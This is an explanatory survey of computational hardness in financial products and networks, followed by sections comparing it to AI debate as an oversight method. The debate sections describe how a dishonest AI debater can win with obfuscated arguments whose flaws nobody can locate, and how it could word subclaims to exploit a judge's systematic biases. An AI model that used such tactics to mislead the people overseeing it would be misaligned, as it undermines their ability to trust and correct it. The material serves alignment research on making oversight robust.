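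Cordell and colleagues counted how often bonds recurred across the market but did not look for dense groups within a dealer's portfolio. *Technical Perspective* asked in 2011 whether sellers were using booby-trapped CDOs to their advantage. None of the studies above reports finding a booby-trapped CDO, and Arora and colleagues never claimed to have found one.

Few economists seem to have taken up the question. RePEc, an index of economics research, lists only two later works that cite the 2009 version of *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products*, one on measuring the complexity of regulation and the other on noise trading. The list is incomplete, since it omits Zuckerman's paper.

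## Other hardness results about financial products and networks

In the 2009 result, the buyer loses money because a dishonest seller has hidden bad assets in the derivatives. Later researchers found problems in finance that are computationally hard even when everyone is honest and has the same information. Some come from contracts built on other contracts, and others from the claims banks hold on each other.

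### Options on options

A put option is the right to sell an asset on a given date at a fixed price, called the strike, and a call option is the right to buy it. The asset can itself be an option. *The computational hardness of pricing compound options* (Braverman and Pasricha, 2014) studies chains of such options on a single security. It assumes the buyer has a complete and correct model of the future, so the seller has no extra information.

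Suppose the security pays $1 or nothing, depending on coin tosses, and anyone can quickly compute the payoff once the results are known. The first layer consists of two puts with a strike of 50 cents, which the holder can use just before the last toss. By then the security is worth $1, 50 cents or nothing, depending on whether both, one or neither of the possible results would make it pay. The puts are worthless in the first two cases and worth 50 cents each in the third. The second layer consists of two puts on the first layer, which the holder can use one toss earlier, and so on back to the start.

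With two tosses and two layers, the chain is worth $1 if, for each result of the first toss, some result of the second makes the security pay, and nothing otherwise. For example, a security that pays $1 when the two tosses match is worth 50 cents, and the chain built on it is worth $1. If the security instead pays only on two heads, it is worth 25 cents and the chain is worth nothing.

With more tosses, the condition keeps alternating. For every first toss there must be a second toss such that, for every third toss, there is a fourth, and so on. Checking this condition is like asking whether the second player in a long game can always win. Such questions are among the hardest in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE contains all of NP, so pricing the chain is at least as hard as any NP-complete problem. A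 polynomial amount of memory is also enough to price the chain, because a computer can go through the possible futures one at a time and reuse its memory.

Chains of options can be hard to price because they magnify tiny differences in probability. If the chain uses calls instead of puts, it is worth $1 when the security pays after every possible sequence of tosses, and nothing when it fails to pay after even one. With 100 tosses, a single sequence has a probability of less than one in 10³⁰, yet a failure in that sequence alone lowers the price from $1 to zero. The binary CDO-squared also magnifies small differences, but by far less.

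Nobody sells options with 100 layers, so Braverman and Pasricha also considered products with three or four layers of tranches on a debt that the borrower will either repay or not. The first tranche pays nothing if the market-implied chance of repayment is later *p* or less, pays in full if it is at least *p* + *δ*, and pays proportionally in between. The second tranche's payoff depends on the price of the first in the same way.

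Let *p* be 10 percent and *δ* be 1 percent. To price one layer, a buyer may have to distinguish a 10 percent chance of repayment from an 11 percent chance, which takes about *p*/*δ*² = 1,000 simulations, ignoring constants. To price two layers, the buyer may have to distinguish 10.10 percent from 10.11 percent, which takes about 10 million. In general, *k* layers take about *p*/*δ*^(2*k*) simulations, so three layers with a *δ* of 0.1 percent take about 10¹⁷.

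This bound needs no unproved assumption, but it covers only buyers who draw samples from a model without looking inside it. It also implies that a firm with more computing power has an advantage, which Braverman and Pasricha suggest may help explain why financial firms spend so much on computing. But with three layers, ten times as many simulations reduce the smallest difference a firm can detect by only about a third.

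They leave open whether pricing would become easy if a rule capped how much a layered product could gain or lose. If so, the hardness comes mainly from extreme leverage.

### Small shocks to a network

In *Sensitivity and Computational Complexity in Financial Networks*, Hemenway and Khanna (2018) asked how many institutions a small fall in asset prices could bring down. They used a model by the economists Matthew Elliott, Benjamin Golub and Matthew Jackson, in which institutions own shares in outside assets and in one another. If an institution's value drops below a threshold, it fails and loses more value at once, which can make its owners fail too.

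A regulator in this model knows every holding and every price, and could easily compute the failures if she knew which assets were about to fall. But she knows only a limit on the total fall, and she wants to find the worst case within it.

The proof starts from any bipartite graph with *n* points in each row. Every point in the first row becomes a bank that owns one asset and fails if that asset drops slightly. Every point in the second row becomes a bank that owns small shares in its neighbours and fails if *K* of them fail. If the limit on the total fall allows only *K* assets to drop, then at most *K* banks in the first row can fail, and a bank in the second row fails only if it owns shares in all *K* of them. The shock can therefore make *K* banks fail in each row only if those banks form a *balanced clique*, two groups of *K* points with every possible edge between them.

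Finding the largest balanced clique is NP-hard. The construction adds more banks to widen the gap between good and bad cases. Suppose *K* is 100 and there are 98 extra banks for every pair of original ones. If the graph contains a 100-by-100 clique, the shock can cause 10,000 failures. If its largest clique is 10 by 10, the same shock can cause at most 1,090. A regulator who could estimate the number of failures even roughly could tell these graphs apart, but complexity theorists have good reasons to think that telling them apart is also hard.

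A clique is the extreme form of the dense subgraph that the seller of CDOs plants, but here nobody has to plant it or know where it is. Hemenway and Khanna stress that their result does not address how likely the worst shock is. That shock may be so unlikely that an ordinary stress test, which looks for typical losses, gives a good picture of the risk.

Their other theorem concerns missing data. If banks own large parts of each other, money circulates among them, and a small stake can be worth a surprising amount. In one of their examples, two banks each keep only 5 percent of themselves and own nearly all the rest of each other. A stake of 0.1 percent in one of them is then worth about 1 percent of all the assets in the system. A regulator who did not know who held the stake would misjudge the holder's value by that amount. More computing would not correct this error, because it comes from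 a lack of information.

### Who can pay whom

Credit default swaps make it hard to solve a more basic problem, finding the share of its debts that each bank can pay after a shock. This share is the bank's *recovery rate*. When some banks cannot pay in full, others have less money to pay their own debts, so the *clearing problem* is to find recovery rates for all the banks that are consistent with each other. If banks have only ordinary debts, an algorithm can solve this problem in polynomial time.

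*The Computational Complexity of Financial Networks with Credit Default Swaps* (Schuldenzucker, Seuken and Battiston, 2017) adds credit default swaps to a network of banks. In each swap, one bank insures another against a third bank's failure to pay its debts. If the third bank, *k*, has a recovery rate of *r*ₖ, a swap with a face value of *c* pays *c*(1 − *r*ₖ). The amount a bank owes may therefore depend on the recovery rate of a bank it has no direct dealings with.

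Suppose bank V owes $1, and its only asset is a $1 swap on bank U, sold by a third bank that can always pay. V receives $1 and pays in full if U pays nothing, but receives and pays nothing if U pays in full. V's recovery rate is therefore one minus U's, so the swap acts like the NOT gate in a computer chip. Schuldenzucker and colleagues could turn a logic circuit into a network of contracts by combining small groups of banks like this one.

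If bankruptcy costs money, the rates may have no consistent solution. For example, a bank might owe $1, hold $3 of swaps on itself, and lose half its incoming payments if it goes bankrupt. If it pays in full, the swaps bring in nothing, so it cannot pay. If it defaults, the only consistent rate is 60 percent of its debt, but the swaps then bring in $1.20, which is enough to pay in full. Real banks cannot insure themselves, but a loop of several banks can have the same effect. Schuldenzucker and colleagues attached such a loop to the output of a circuit so that the network has a solution only if some input makes the circuit output "true". Deciding whether a solution exists is therefore NP-complete, even if approximate solutions count.

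Without bankruptcy costs, a solution always exists, but finding even an approximate one is PPAD-complete. PPAD is a class of problems for which a theorem guarantees a solution but doesn't give a fast way to find it. Finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game is also PPAD-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems in the class.

The hardness depends on *naked* swaps, whose holders do not own the debt they insure. A holder who owns $1 of a bank's debt and a $1 swap on the same bank receives *r* from the debt and 1 − *r* from the swap, for a total of $1 as long as the swap's writer can pay. If every swap is covered in this way, no bank gains from another's default, and a simple iterative method quickly finds an approximate solution. But Schuldenzucker and colleagues quote a New York insurance regulator's estimate that naked swaps made up 80 percent of the market.

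Regulators have also pushed banks to trade swaps through well-funded central institutions. Ioannidis, de Keijzer and Ventre (2023) showed in *Clearing Financial Networks with Derivatives* that approximate clearing is still PPAD-hard if one such institution writes every swap. If regulators also ban naked swaps, a polynomial-time algorithm finds the exact solution.

### How rough an answer is still hard

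The 2017 proof covered only very small errors. An error of *ε* means that each bank's reported rate may differ by up to *ε* from the rate implied by the other banks' rates. If only errors below 1 percentage point were hard to achieve, regulators would have little to worry about. An error of 0.5 is trivial to achieve, because a computer can report a rate of 50 percent for every bank that might default.

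Ioannidis and colleagues calculated that the original proof worked only for errors below 1/150, and raised the limit to about 0.048. *Improved Hardness Results for the Clearing Problem in Financial Networks* (Dohn, Hansen and Klinkby, 2024) reached about 0.101 by using the NOT-like behavior of swaps more directly. Its definition of an approximate solution is stricter, since a bank with clearly more assets than debts must have a rate of exactly 1. The paper also showed that deciding whether a given bank can avoid default in an exact solution is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations has a real solution, a problem that is probably harder than anything in NP.

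Most of the remaining gap closed in October 2026. *Tight Inapproximability for Generalized Circuits* (Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos, 2026) finds that solving the abstract circuits behind the 2017 proof is PPAD-complete for errors below 1/6 and takes polynomial time for errors of 1/6 or more. A proof that starts from these circuits therefore cannot show hardness for much larger errors. *Approximate clearing in financial networks with credit default swaps* (Čertík, 2026) starts instead from a stronger problem, Pure-Circuit, whose wires carry 0, 1 or an undefined value. It reports that clearing is PPAD-hard for errors below about 0.253 and takes polynomial time above about 0.283.

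A regulator would have little use for rates that are off by 25 percentage points, so if Čertík is right, no fast method gives useful answers for every network. His paper is a single-author preprint. He developed the proofs with the help of AI tools and does not claim that anyone else has verified them. Even without his result, the older limit of 0.101 is large enough to matter.

These theorems concern worst-case networks, which the proofs build from artificial gates. Schuldenzucker and colleagues describe stress tests that cover between 100 and 150 banks. That is too many to check every combination of defaults, but nobody has shown that real networks of this size resemble the worst-case ones.

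### Markets in which valuation is hard

Trading might help people solve a problem that few could solve alone. Bossaerts, Bowman and colleagues (2024), in *Resource Allocation, Computational Complexity, and Market Design*, tested this in three experiments with human traders. The task was the *knapsack problem*, which is to choose the most valuable combination of indivisible items whose total cost fits a budget. The problem is NP-hard. The University of Melbourne's description of the research program, *Asset pricing and computational complexity*, compares the problem to valuing a firm that has to choose among projects.

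Here the traders have to work out what a security is worth, whereas in an ordinary market experiment each trader has a few clues about its value and prices combine those clues. Sampling combinations at random helps little, and people rarely try it.

When the experimenters offered a complete set of securities, prices were noisy and knowledge of the solution spread poorly. *Computational Complexity and Asset Pricing*, an earlier account of the work by Bossaerts, Bowman and colleagues, reports that traders still used prices and trading volumes to improve their own choices. Prices became accurate and the solution spread well when the experimenters instead offered only one security, carefully chosen for each problem. The idea of using a single security came from *oracles*, imaginary devices in computer science that answer one kind of question immediately.

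The experiments are the closest thing to a laboratory test of knowledge gaps caused by computational difficulty. Unlike in the 2009 result, some traders knew more only because they had worked harder or reasoned better, and none had designed the problem to mislead the others. A market that spreads what the best solvers know might not expose a deliberately hidden flaw, because the only person who knows about the flaw profits from keeping quiet.

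Trading can also make buying decisions hard. In *How Computational Complexity Can Restore General Equilibrium in Markets with Indivisible Goods*, Bossaerts, Ioannidis and colleagues (2026) propose an equilibrium in which prices settle where it is hard to work out the best purchase. This would let supply match demand in markets where it could not if every buyer chose perfectly.

### Who knows the answer

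| Problem | Source of the hardness | Assumption | Hard inputs | Who holds a secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pricing long chains of options (Braverman and Pasricha) | Composition | P ≠ PSPACE | Worst case | Nobody |
| Finding the most failures a shock can cause (Hemenway and Khanna) | Network | P ≠ NP, or stronger for estimates | Worst case | Nobody |
| Approximate clearing with swaps (Schuldenzucker and colleagues) | Network | P ≠ PPAD | Worst case | Nobody |
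| Detecting a trap in CDOs (Arora and colleagues) | Planting | Densest subgraph assumption | Average case | The seller |

The first three results rest on more standard assumptions than the 2009 result, but they prove less about any particular contract or network. In them, the seller also has no advantage over a buyer with an equally good computer, because both must solve the same problem to find the price. In the 2009 result, the seller planted the dense subgraph himself, so he has no hard problem to solve, and the buyer cannot catch up by buying the same computer. A public graph like Zuckerman's removes this advantage but would not help with the other three problems.

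Planting can be combined with the other sources of hardness. For example, an issuer could write a chain of calls on a security that depends on 1,661 coin tosses, enough to encode any 500-digit number in binary. The issuer multiplies two secret 500-digit primes to get a product that ends in 7, and prints it in the contract. The security pays $1 unless the tosses encode a number that ends in 3 and divides the product.

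The security is practically certain to pay, whatever the factors are. But the two primes must end in either 3 and 9 or 1 and 7. If they end in 3 and 9, one sequence of tosses makes the security fail, so the chain of calls is worthless. Otherwise the chain is worth $1. The issuer knows which pair it is, but the buyer would have to find the last digits of the factors, as with the factoring derivative of Arora and colleagues. Keeping this secret depends on those digits being hard to find on average, not on the PSPACE-hardness of option chains.

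## What the result says about checking an adversary's argument

A buyer who examines a portfolio is checking the work of a seller who may want to deceive him. People who train artificial intelligence (AI) systems face a similar problem when the systems do work too complicated for a person to check in full. One proposed solution, called *debate*, has a weakness that resembles the seller's trap.

### Debate before a weaker judge

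Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018. Two AI systems argue about the answer to a question, and a less capable human judge decides who wins. The verdict becomes the reward that trains both systems.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI system that submits a large piece of code. Its opponent claims that one function returns the wrong value. The system defends the function by tracing it step by step, and the opponent objects to one step, a library call. The system cites the library's documentation, and the opponent replies that the documentation describes a different version. The judge then only has to check which version is in use.

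In this kind of recursive debate, each round breaks a claim into smaller ones and continues with one of them. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, a polynomial-time judge can reach the right answer to any problem in PSPACE. Real debaters have limited computing power, and a dishonest one can exploit that.

### Flaws that neither side can find

Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (2020), tested debate with human debaters and judges on physics questions. They found ways to stop several dishonest tactics. For example, if a debater used an ambiguous word and settled on a meaning later, her opponent could put questions to a copy of her that did not know how the debate had continued. (In the human trials, someone had to play the copy.)

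Researchers studying debate found no remedy for what they call an *obfuscated argument*. The dishonest debater breaks a false claim into many plausible steps, only a few of which are wrong, and neither debater knows which. The honest debater can say only that each step has a small chance of being false.

Their simplest example concerns RSA-2048, a published number with 617 digits. Both debaters can run a fast test that shows it is not prime, but the dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factors. She picks a number *X* and argues in two steps, first that there are no factors below *X* and then that there are none above it. At least one step must be false, but the honest debater does not know which.

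She can keep dividing the range in half. The smaller factor of RSA-2048 lies below its square root, which has 1,024 binary digits, so if her opponent could always name the half containing the factor, he would find it after about 1,024 answers. Nobody knows how to do that in a feasible amount of time, so he has to guess, and his guesses will almost certainly lead to a number that is not a factor. The judge then sees him object to the true statement that this number is not a factor.

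Barnes and Christiano think a careful judge could handle this example by learning that factoring is much harder than checking the proof behind a primality test. They found the physics arguments harder to tell apart. Two honest arguments had reached about 30 steps each when less than half of each was written out. The two sides disagreed by at most about 4 percentage points on any single step, so the judge often had to be at least 99 percent sure of a step to favor the honest side. Even 99 percent confidence in each step is not enough for a long argument, because if 60 steps each have an independent 99 percent chance of being right, the chance that all are right is only 55 percent.

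They also describe a general recipe in which the dishonest debater picks a subclaim that has about an even chance of being true if her answer is wrong. She argues that the subclaim is true and that it implies her answer. One of these two steps must be false, but nobody knows which. She can split each step into two more in the same way, so ten rounds produce about a thousand steps.

*MA* is the class of problems for which a randomized polynomial-time method can check a written proof. Barnes and Christiano conclude that if the debaters are limited to polynomial time, a judge can trust only answers in this class. This is a much weaker result than PSPACE. In effect, the debaters could write out the whole argument and have a machine check every step.

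Under the usual rules, a debater loses if he cannot identify a flaw in his opponent's argument. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) describes obfuscation as a way for a dishonest debater to force a draw, because either debater can make an argument whose flaws the other cannot identify.

### Pools and arguments

Brown-Cohen and colleagues do not cite the 2009 result, which predates AI debate by almost a decade. The comparison below is an inference from the two lines of research.

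| Derivatives | Arguments |
|---|---|
| Asset class | Premise, which may support several claims |
| Lemon | False premise |
| Binary CDO | Intermediate claim that fails if too many of its premises are false |
| Binary CDO-squared | Conclusion that rests on many intermediate claims |
| Buyer who has been cheated | Honest debater |
| Court that hears his complaint | Judge |

Both deceptions work because small errors can overturn the result. The seller in the earlier example made a CDO-squared worthless by trapping 158 of its 100,000 products. Similarly, one false step is enough to invalidate a mathematical proof.

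The ex post case is the closest match to the debate. A buyer whose CDO-squared has failed can be nearly certain that the seller planted a trap, but if the search problem behind Theorems 10 and 11 is hard, he cannot identify the trapped products. The honest debater is in the same position after he runs the primality test. Both know that something is wrong and have to persuade someone who wants to be shown where the problem is.

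Until the assets pay or default, the buyer does not know whether the seller has hidden bad assets in the derivatives. This makes his position more like that of the judge, who cannot tell an honest argument from an obfuscated one.

The trap in a portfolio lies in the pattern of connections between products and classes. An obfuscated argument can have a very simple pattern, such as a range of numbers repeatedly divided in half, but its flaw is hard to find because the individual steps are hard to check.

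### Where the comparison breaks down

In the factoring examples, the main difference is that the maker of Arora and colleagues' derivative knows the factors of the number in the contract, while neither side in the debate about RSA-2048 knows its factors.

A dishonest debater therefore does not need a secret and may not even need a plan. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that obfuscation arose naturally in the human experiments. Unplanned obfuscation is also harder to expose afterwards, since there may be no insider who knows where the flaw is.

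The buyer in the 2009 model has nobody to help him, whereas a debate includes a capable opponent with a reason to look for flaws. But an opponent with the same computing power as the buyer would be no better at finding a dense subgraph. The opponent would help only if the buyer wasn't already trying the known methods, and many real buyers weren't trying them.

A buyer can also refuse to trade or offer less, just as a judge could reject every argument that might be obfuscated. Barnes has said that this would keep out false claims, but that it is hard to do so without also rejecting honest arguments. Buyers who discount every portfolio likewise penalize honest sellers, who may leave the market.

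The evidence for hardness is different too. The densest subgraph assumption specifies how the seller makes his portfolios, so anyone can try to refute it with an algorithm. Factoring rests on a similar assumption, but no one has described a distribution of physics arguments whose flaws are hard to find. Barnes and Christiano rely on examples and on the lack of an obvious way to tell good arguments from bad ones.

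Their debates also involved a gap in concepts. An expert may know an answer through ideas and experience that a layperson lacks. An argument built from steps the layperson understands may look nothing like the expert's reasoning, so the expert may be unable to find an error in it. The seller and buyer of CDOs, by contrast, share a complete description of the market.

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* (2026), Markus Brunnermeier, who co-wrote the 2009 paper, distinguishes asymmetric information, where one side knows more facts, from "asymmetric understanding", where one side has no concepts with which to interpret the other's decisions. He fears that AI agents in financial markets will create asymmetric understanding. The buyer in the 2009 result fits neither description well, because he understands everything he sees and lacks only the time to work out what it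 implies.

### Planting flaws to test a debater

An honest debater could use the seller's method of making a problem whose answer he already knows. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* considers a debater who claims to know that RSA-2048 has no factor in any of a long list of ranges. Her opponent cannot find the factor, but he can multiply two primes of his own and ask a fresh copy of her about the product. If the copy gives the same confident answers about his number, he has shown that she claimed knowledge she does not have.

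The post calls such a problem a *trapdoor instance*. Planted cliques are another example, since anyone can add a clique to a random graph and remember where it is. A buyer could test a rating agency this way, by asking it to assess a portfolio in which he had planted a trap. The test would be fair only if his portfolio looked like the ones on the market, and the densest subgraph assumption implies that it would if it were suitably made.

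Some problems have no trapdoor that would give their maker an easier way to know the solution. For example, in one version of a proof-of-work puzzle, the solver must find an input that a cryptographic function turns into a prescribed output. Creating such a puzzle together with its solution is as hard as solving one. If the maker were free to choose the output, they could easily create both by picking an input and computing its output.

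A debater could also answer "I don't know" to the test question. A reply under the post concedes that this answer would count against her only if the judge knew the two problems were about equally hard, and that nobody had found a useful way to make this precise.

### The prover-estimator protocol

Brown-Cohen and colleagues take a different approach, which lets the honest side win without finding the flaw. They call the debaters Alice, the prover, and Bob, the estimator. Alice breaks down the claims, and Bob only gives probabilities. A debate goes as follows:

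1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives the probability that the right answer is yes. A random draw with that probability produces a yes or a no, and Alice receives a small reward if it matches her answer.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. She then breaks the claim into a few subclaims.
3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims.
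4. A random draw from these probabilities decides which subclaims count as true, and a fixed rule determines whether the main claim then holds. Over many draws, this shows whether Bob's new estimates agree with his old one. Alice gains if they differ in the direction she named and loses if they differ in the other.
5. Alice picks one subclaim, and the next round begins with Bob's probability for it.
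6. In the last round, a copy of Alice that has not seen the debate supplies the evidence for the remaining claim, and a human judges it. Alice gains or loses according to Bob's error.

Bob loses whatever Alice gains. The rewards grow by a factor of *ρ* each round, so the gain from lying in an early round cannot make up for the loss from being caught later.

Suppose Alice has broken a false claim into ten subclaims, of which exactly one is false, and neither she nor Bob can tell which. Bob can say that one is false and give each a 90 percent chance of being true, which is consistent with his view that the main claim is false. Alice then has to pick a subclaim. She will probably pick a true one, in which case Bob's estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If she repeats this in the next round, his error shrinks to about one point. She therefore gains very little from the obfuscation.

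Now suppose Alice is right. Her claim holds if at least two of three subclaims are true, and all three are. Bob dishonestly gives the claim a 40 percent chance of being true. The debate has one round of subclaims before the judge decides, with successive rewards of up to 1/4, 1/2 and 1. If Bob were honest, Alice would receive 0.25. His lie reduces this first reward to 0.1 on average. If he then tells the truth about the subclaims, his estimates disagree by 60 points and Alice gains another 0.3. If he instead keeps his estimates consistent, he has to understate at least one subclaim by 40 points or more. Alice picks that one, the judge confirms that it is true, and she gains at least another 0.4. Either way, Bob ends up at least 0.15 worse off than if he had been honest.

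### Stability and the guarantee

The honest prover wins in this example because Bob cannot deny the main claim without being badly wrong about some subclaim. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this property *stability*. An argument is *ρ*-stable if, whenever each subclaim is misjudged with probability at most *ε*, the main claim is misjudged with probability at most *ρε*, however the errors are correlated.

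They illustrate it with a drug that two-thirds of studies find effective. To overturn the majority, Bob has to cast doubt on a quarter of the favorable studies. Even if he spreads the doubt evenly by picking that quarter at random, he gives each favorable study a 25 percent chance of being wrong. The majority vote is therefore 4-stable. A proof with *q* steps is only *q*-stable, because Bob can claim that one step, chosen at random, is false, which puts him off by just 1/*q* on each step.

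If Alice is honest, can answer every subclaim correctly and has a *ρ*-stable argument, the main theorem guarantees that she earns at least 1/*ρ*^(*d*+1) on average, where *d* is the number of rounds before the judge decides. This holds whatever Bob does and however much computing power he has.

The other part limits what she can earn by lying. If Alice answers a fraction *c* of the questions correctly, some Bob can hold her average reward to

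*c*/*ρ*^(*d*+1) + *η*.

The smaller *η* is, the more computation Bob needs. This part does not require Alice's arguments to be stable, so an unstable argument may cause a true claim to lose but does not let her gain from false claims. If Alice must commit to a strategy before Bob responds, her best strategy is to answer nearly every question correctly, provided that nearly all of them have stable arguments she can defend.

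Bob can do this because his strategy is allowed to run Alice's, so he can rehearse each round against a copy of her. He starts with equal probabilities, sees which error she would point to, adjusts his estimates, and repeats this until she has nothing left to exploit.

A buyer cannot prepare for a debate by practicing against a copy of the seller. Suppose the buyer in the earlier example estimated that each of the 100,000 products had a 0.16 percent chance of failing. A seller who knew which 158 products were trapped could pick one and show that the estimate for it was wrong by almost 100 percentage points. In a debate, the seller would gain far more from this than he could lose by making a false opening claim.

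A reader raised the same problem in the comments under Brown-Cohen and Irving's (2025) summary, *Prover-Estimator Debate*, asking what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob does not. Irving replied that the protocol assumes the two have similar abilities and that Bob can see Alice's reasoning or its context. He agreed that a much stronger Alice could make arguments Bob could not defend against. The protocol therefore addresses obfuscation by a debater who, unlike the seller, does not know where the flaw is.

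### How stable derivatives are

The definition of stability can also be applied to derivatives, although Brown-Cohen and colleagues do not do this. Suppose 5,000 of the 10,000 assets in a pool default, and a binary CDO pays if there are at most 5,150 defaults. Another 151 defaults would make the CDO fail. If someone picks 151 of the 5,000 paying assets at random and wrongly counts them as defaults, he has only a 3 percent chance of misjudging any given paying asset, but he always misjudges the CDO. The CDO is therefore about 33-stable.

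This number is roughly √*D*/3 when *b* = 3√*D*, so larger pools are less stable. The same feature allowed the seller to make a product fail with a small multiple of √*D* lemons.

The outer layer of the CDO-squared is much more sensitive to error. About five of its 100,000 inner products fail in a clean portfolio, and the layer stops paying when 84 fail. Misjudging a random 79 of the others is enough to reach that threshold, which is an error rate of less than 0.1 percent per product.

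The definition does not apply directly to a tranche, because a tranche can pay in part. A natural substitute is the expected loss as a share of the promised payment. The senior tranche on the same pool promises the payments on 4,850 assets, and each extra default costs it at most one payment. If each paying asset has a probability of at most *ε* of being wrongly counted as a default, the expected loss is greatest when all 5,000 are miscounted together, so that the tranche loses its entire payment with probability *ε*. The tranche is therefore 1-stable, and no payoff that depends on these assets can be more stable if it pays nothing when they all default.

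| Rule | Parts | Stability *ρ* |
|---|---|---|
| Proof in which every step must hold | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| XOR (odd or even) | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Outer layer of a binary CDO-squared | 100,000 | about 1,270 |
| Binary CDO | 10,000 | 33 |
| Majority, two-thirds in favor | Any number | 4 |
| Majority of three | 3 | 2 |
| Senior tranche | 10,000 | 1 |

A low *ρ* is better. Any strict limit on *ρ* would rule out binary products and allow tranched ones, which matches the order of their lemon costs. XOR is an exception. Arora and colleagues proposed it because a few lemons hardly change its chance of paying, but misjudging a single asset always reverses its outcome.

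The tree of majorities does well by both standards. Each group of three is 2-stable, so a tree with eight rounds has a *ρ*^*d* of 2⁸ = 256, compared with 6,561 assets at the bottom. It also takes at least 256 lemons to guarantee that the tree fails. In debate, *ρ*^*d* is roughly how many debates the trainers have to run before they see a useful signal.

These figures compare payoff rules. Nobody could run the protocol on a whole pool in one step, because Bob would have to give a probability for each of 2^10,000 combinations. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require each claim to have only a few subclaims.

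Even then, the theorem's upper limit on Bob's computation can be very large. For a tree of eight rounds with three subclaims each, and a tolerance *η* of one-tenth of the honest reward, the limit is about 2.6 trillion steps, multiplied by the length of the question and an unknown constant. A real Bob may need far less.

### Objections to the stability condition

Commenting on Brown-Cohen and Irving's summary, Barnes praised the technical work but doubted that it should change anyone's mind about whether obfuscation is a serious problem. She read the stability condition in the first version as ruling out any argument in which errors can accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step to be correct. She also wrote that the protocol did not solve the examples in the 2020 post, because the honest arguments there were long and depended on many steps at once.

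In the first version, the condition limited changes in conditional probabilities, meaning the chance that a subclaim is true given the earlier ones, which led to a mistake in the main theorem. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and corrected the mistake, and the July 2026 version instead limits the error in each subclaim's overall probability.

The corrected theorem allows a proof with *q* steps per round, but then *ρ* equals *q*. The number of debates needed for a useful signal grows like *q*^*d*, which is the number of steps in the whole argument, so the protocol saves no work over checking every step. Barnes's objection therefore no longer rules out long proofs, but it still applies to them because of the number of debates they need.

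It may be impossible to produce a stable argument for some true claims. Barnes mentions a system that has learned to translate without paired texts. It may translate well but have no compact argument for a particular translation. An honest prover in this position would lose, like an honest seller whose products buyers will not accept.

The theorem shows only that a good Bob exists. The method that constructs him needs the true answers, which nobody has, so training would have to find him. Jacob Pfau, who researches debate, asked in the comments whether this might make the result too weak to matter in practice.

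The theorem also assumes that the human judge's answers are correct. Another commenter, Charlie Steiner, asked what would happen if people consistently rated negatively worded claims as improbable. Alice could then word her subclaims to exploit this. Irving agreed that systematic errors were a major problem. Assuming correct answers does more harm here than the simple model of defaults does in the 2009 result, because the protocol is supposed to provide a guarantee.

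### Fixing the structure in advance

Zuckerman's fixed graph protects a buyer without an opponent's help, even against a seller with unlimited computing power. Alice, by contrast, can break down a claim however she likes, and the protocol relies on rewards to make dishonest choices unprofitable. The protocol's guarantee holds only on average over many questions.

Both methods depend on payoffs that do not jump. Debate relies on stability in the same way that Zuckerman's proof relies on a limit on the loss per lemon. His theorem does not cover binary CDOs, which are also less stable than the products it covers.

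Arguments are harder to standardize than asset pools. Every seller can use the same published graph to assign assets to pools, but no one can prescribe the steps of an argument before knowing the question.

One option is to require a complete argument. In the protocol from *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024), the first debater writes out every step, and the second points to one that is wrong. An honest debater can win with polynomial work even if the opponent does exponentially more. This avoids obfuscation because the argument has no large steps left to break down. But the full argument may be far too long to write, which was the reason for using recursion.

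Another option is to prescribe the form of an argument but not its content. Brown-Cohen and Irving report that a stable argument exists for a claim if it has enough independent pieces of evidence. The construction takes repeated majority votes, a method John von Neumann used to build reliable machines from unreliable parts. It resembles Arora and colleagues' tree.

Someone would then have to check that the evidence is independent. With CDOs, shared assets appear in the public list of pools, but two studies may share a mistaken method or a faulty data source without any sign of it in the argument. Brown-Cohen and Irving leave open whether a human judge can tell if three pieces of evidence are independent.

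Mathematical claims are seldom stable, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters prove them in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. They would keep debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence. Brunnermeier similarly calls for "strict and blunt" rules instead of finely adjusted ones where people cannot follow an AI agent's reasoning, though he describes his proposals as speculative.

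### Evidence from experiments

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have directly tested how often AI debaters make obfuscated arguments or win with them. Irving wrote in the comments that experiments since 2020 had been too underpowered to detect the problem.

In many of these experiments, the debaters could read a text that the judge could not see. The honest debater could then expose false statements fairly easily by looking up the relevant passage. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reports that without this advantage, debate does not do significantly better than asking the weaker judge model for the answer. It also describes obfuscated arguments as an open problem.

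*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) offers some indirect evidence. Language models persuaded judges more often when they defended positions that matched their beliefs, which would help honest debaters if those beliefs were correct. But the models could produce more elaborate and higher-quality arguments when they defended the opposite position. The experiment did not test whether these arguments contained flaws that an opponent could not find.

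Barnes is now less certain that her recipe works for every false claim, and she considers it plausible that the recipe fails under fairly weak assumptions about how a debater's knowledge fits together. She also thinks the honest debaters in her experiments may have used poor tactics and could have relied more on independent lines of evidence.

She would like new trials to use well-trained human judges and to test whether debate reaches the right answer very reliably, instead of whether it beats a baseline by a statistically significant margin. Pfau has suggested a test in which the debaters, but not the judge, can see a textbook proof. They argue about whether the book uses a particular theorem to prove another. A dishonest debater could present a different but correct proof. The honest one would then have to explain why the book's author would have chosen another route, and it is unclear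 what independent evidence could support that explanation.
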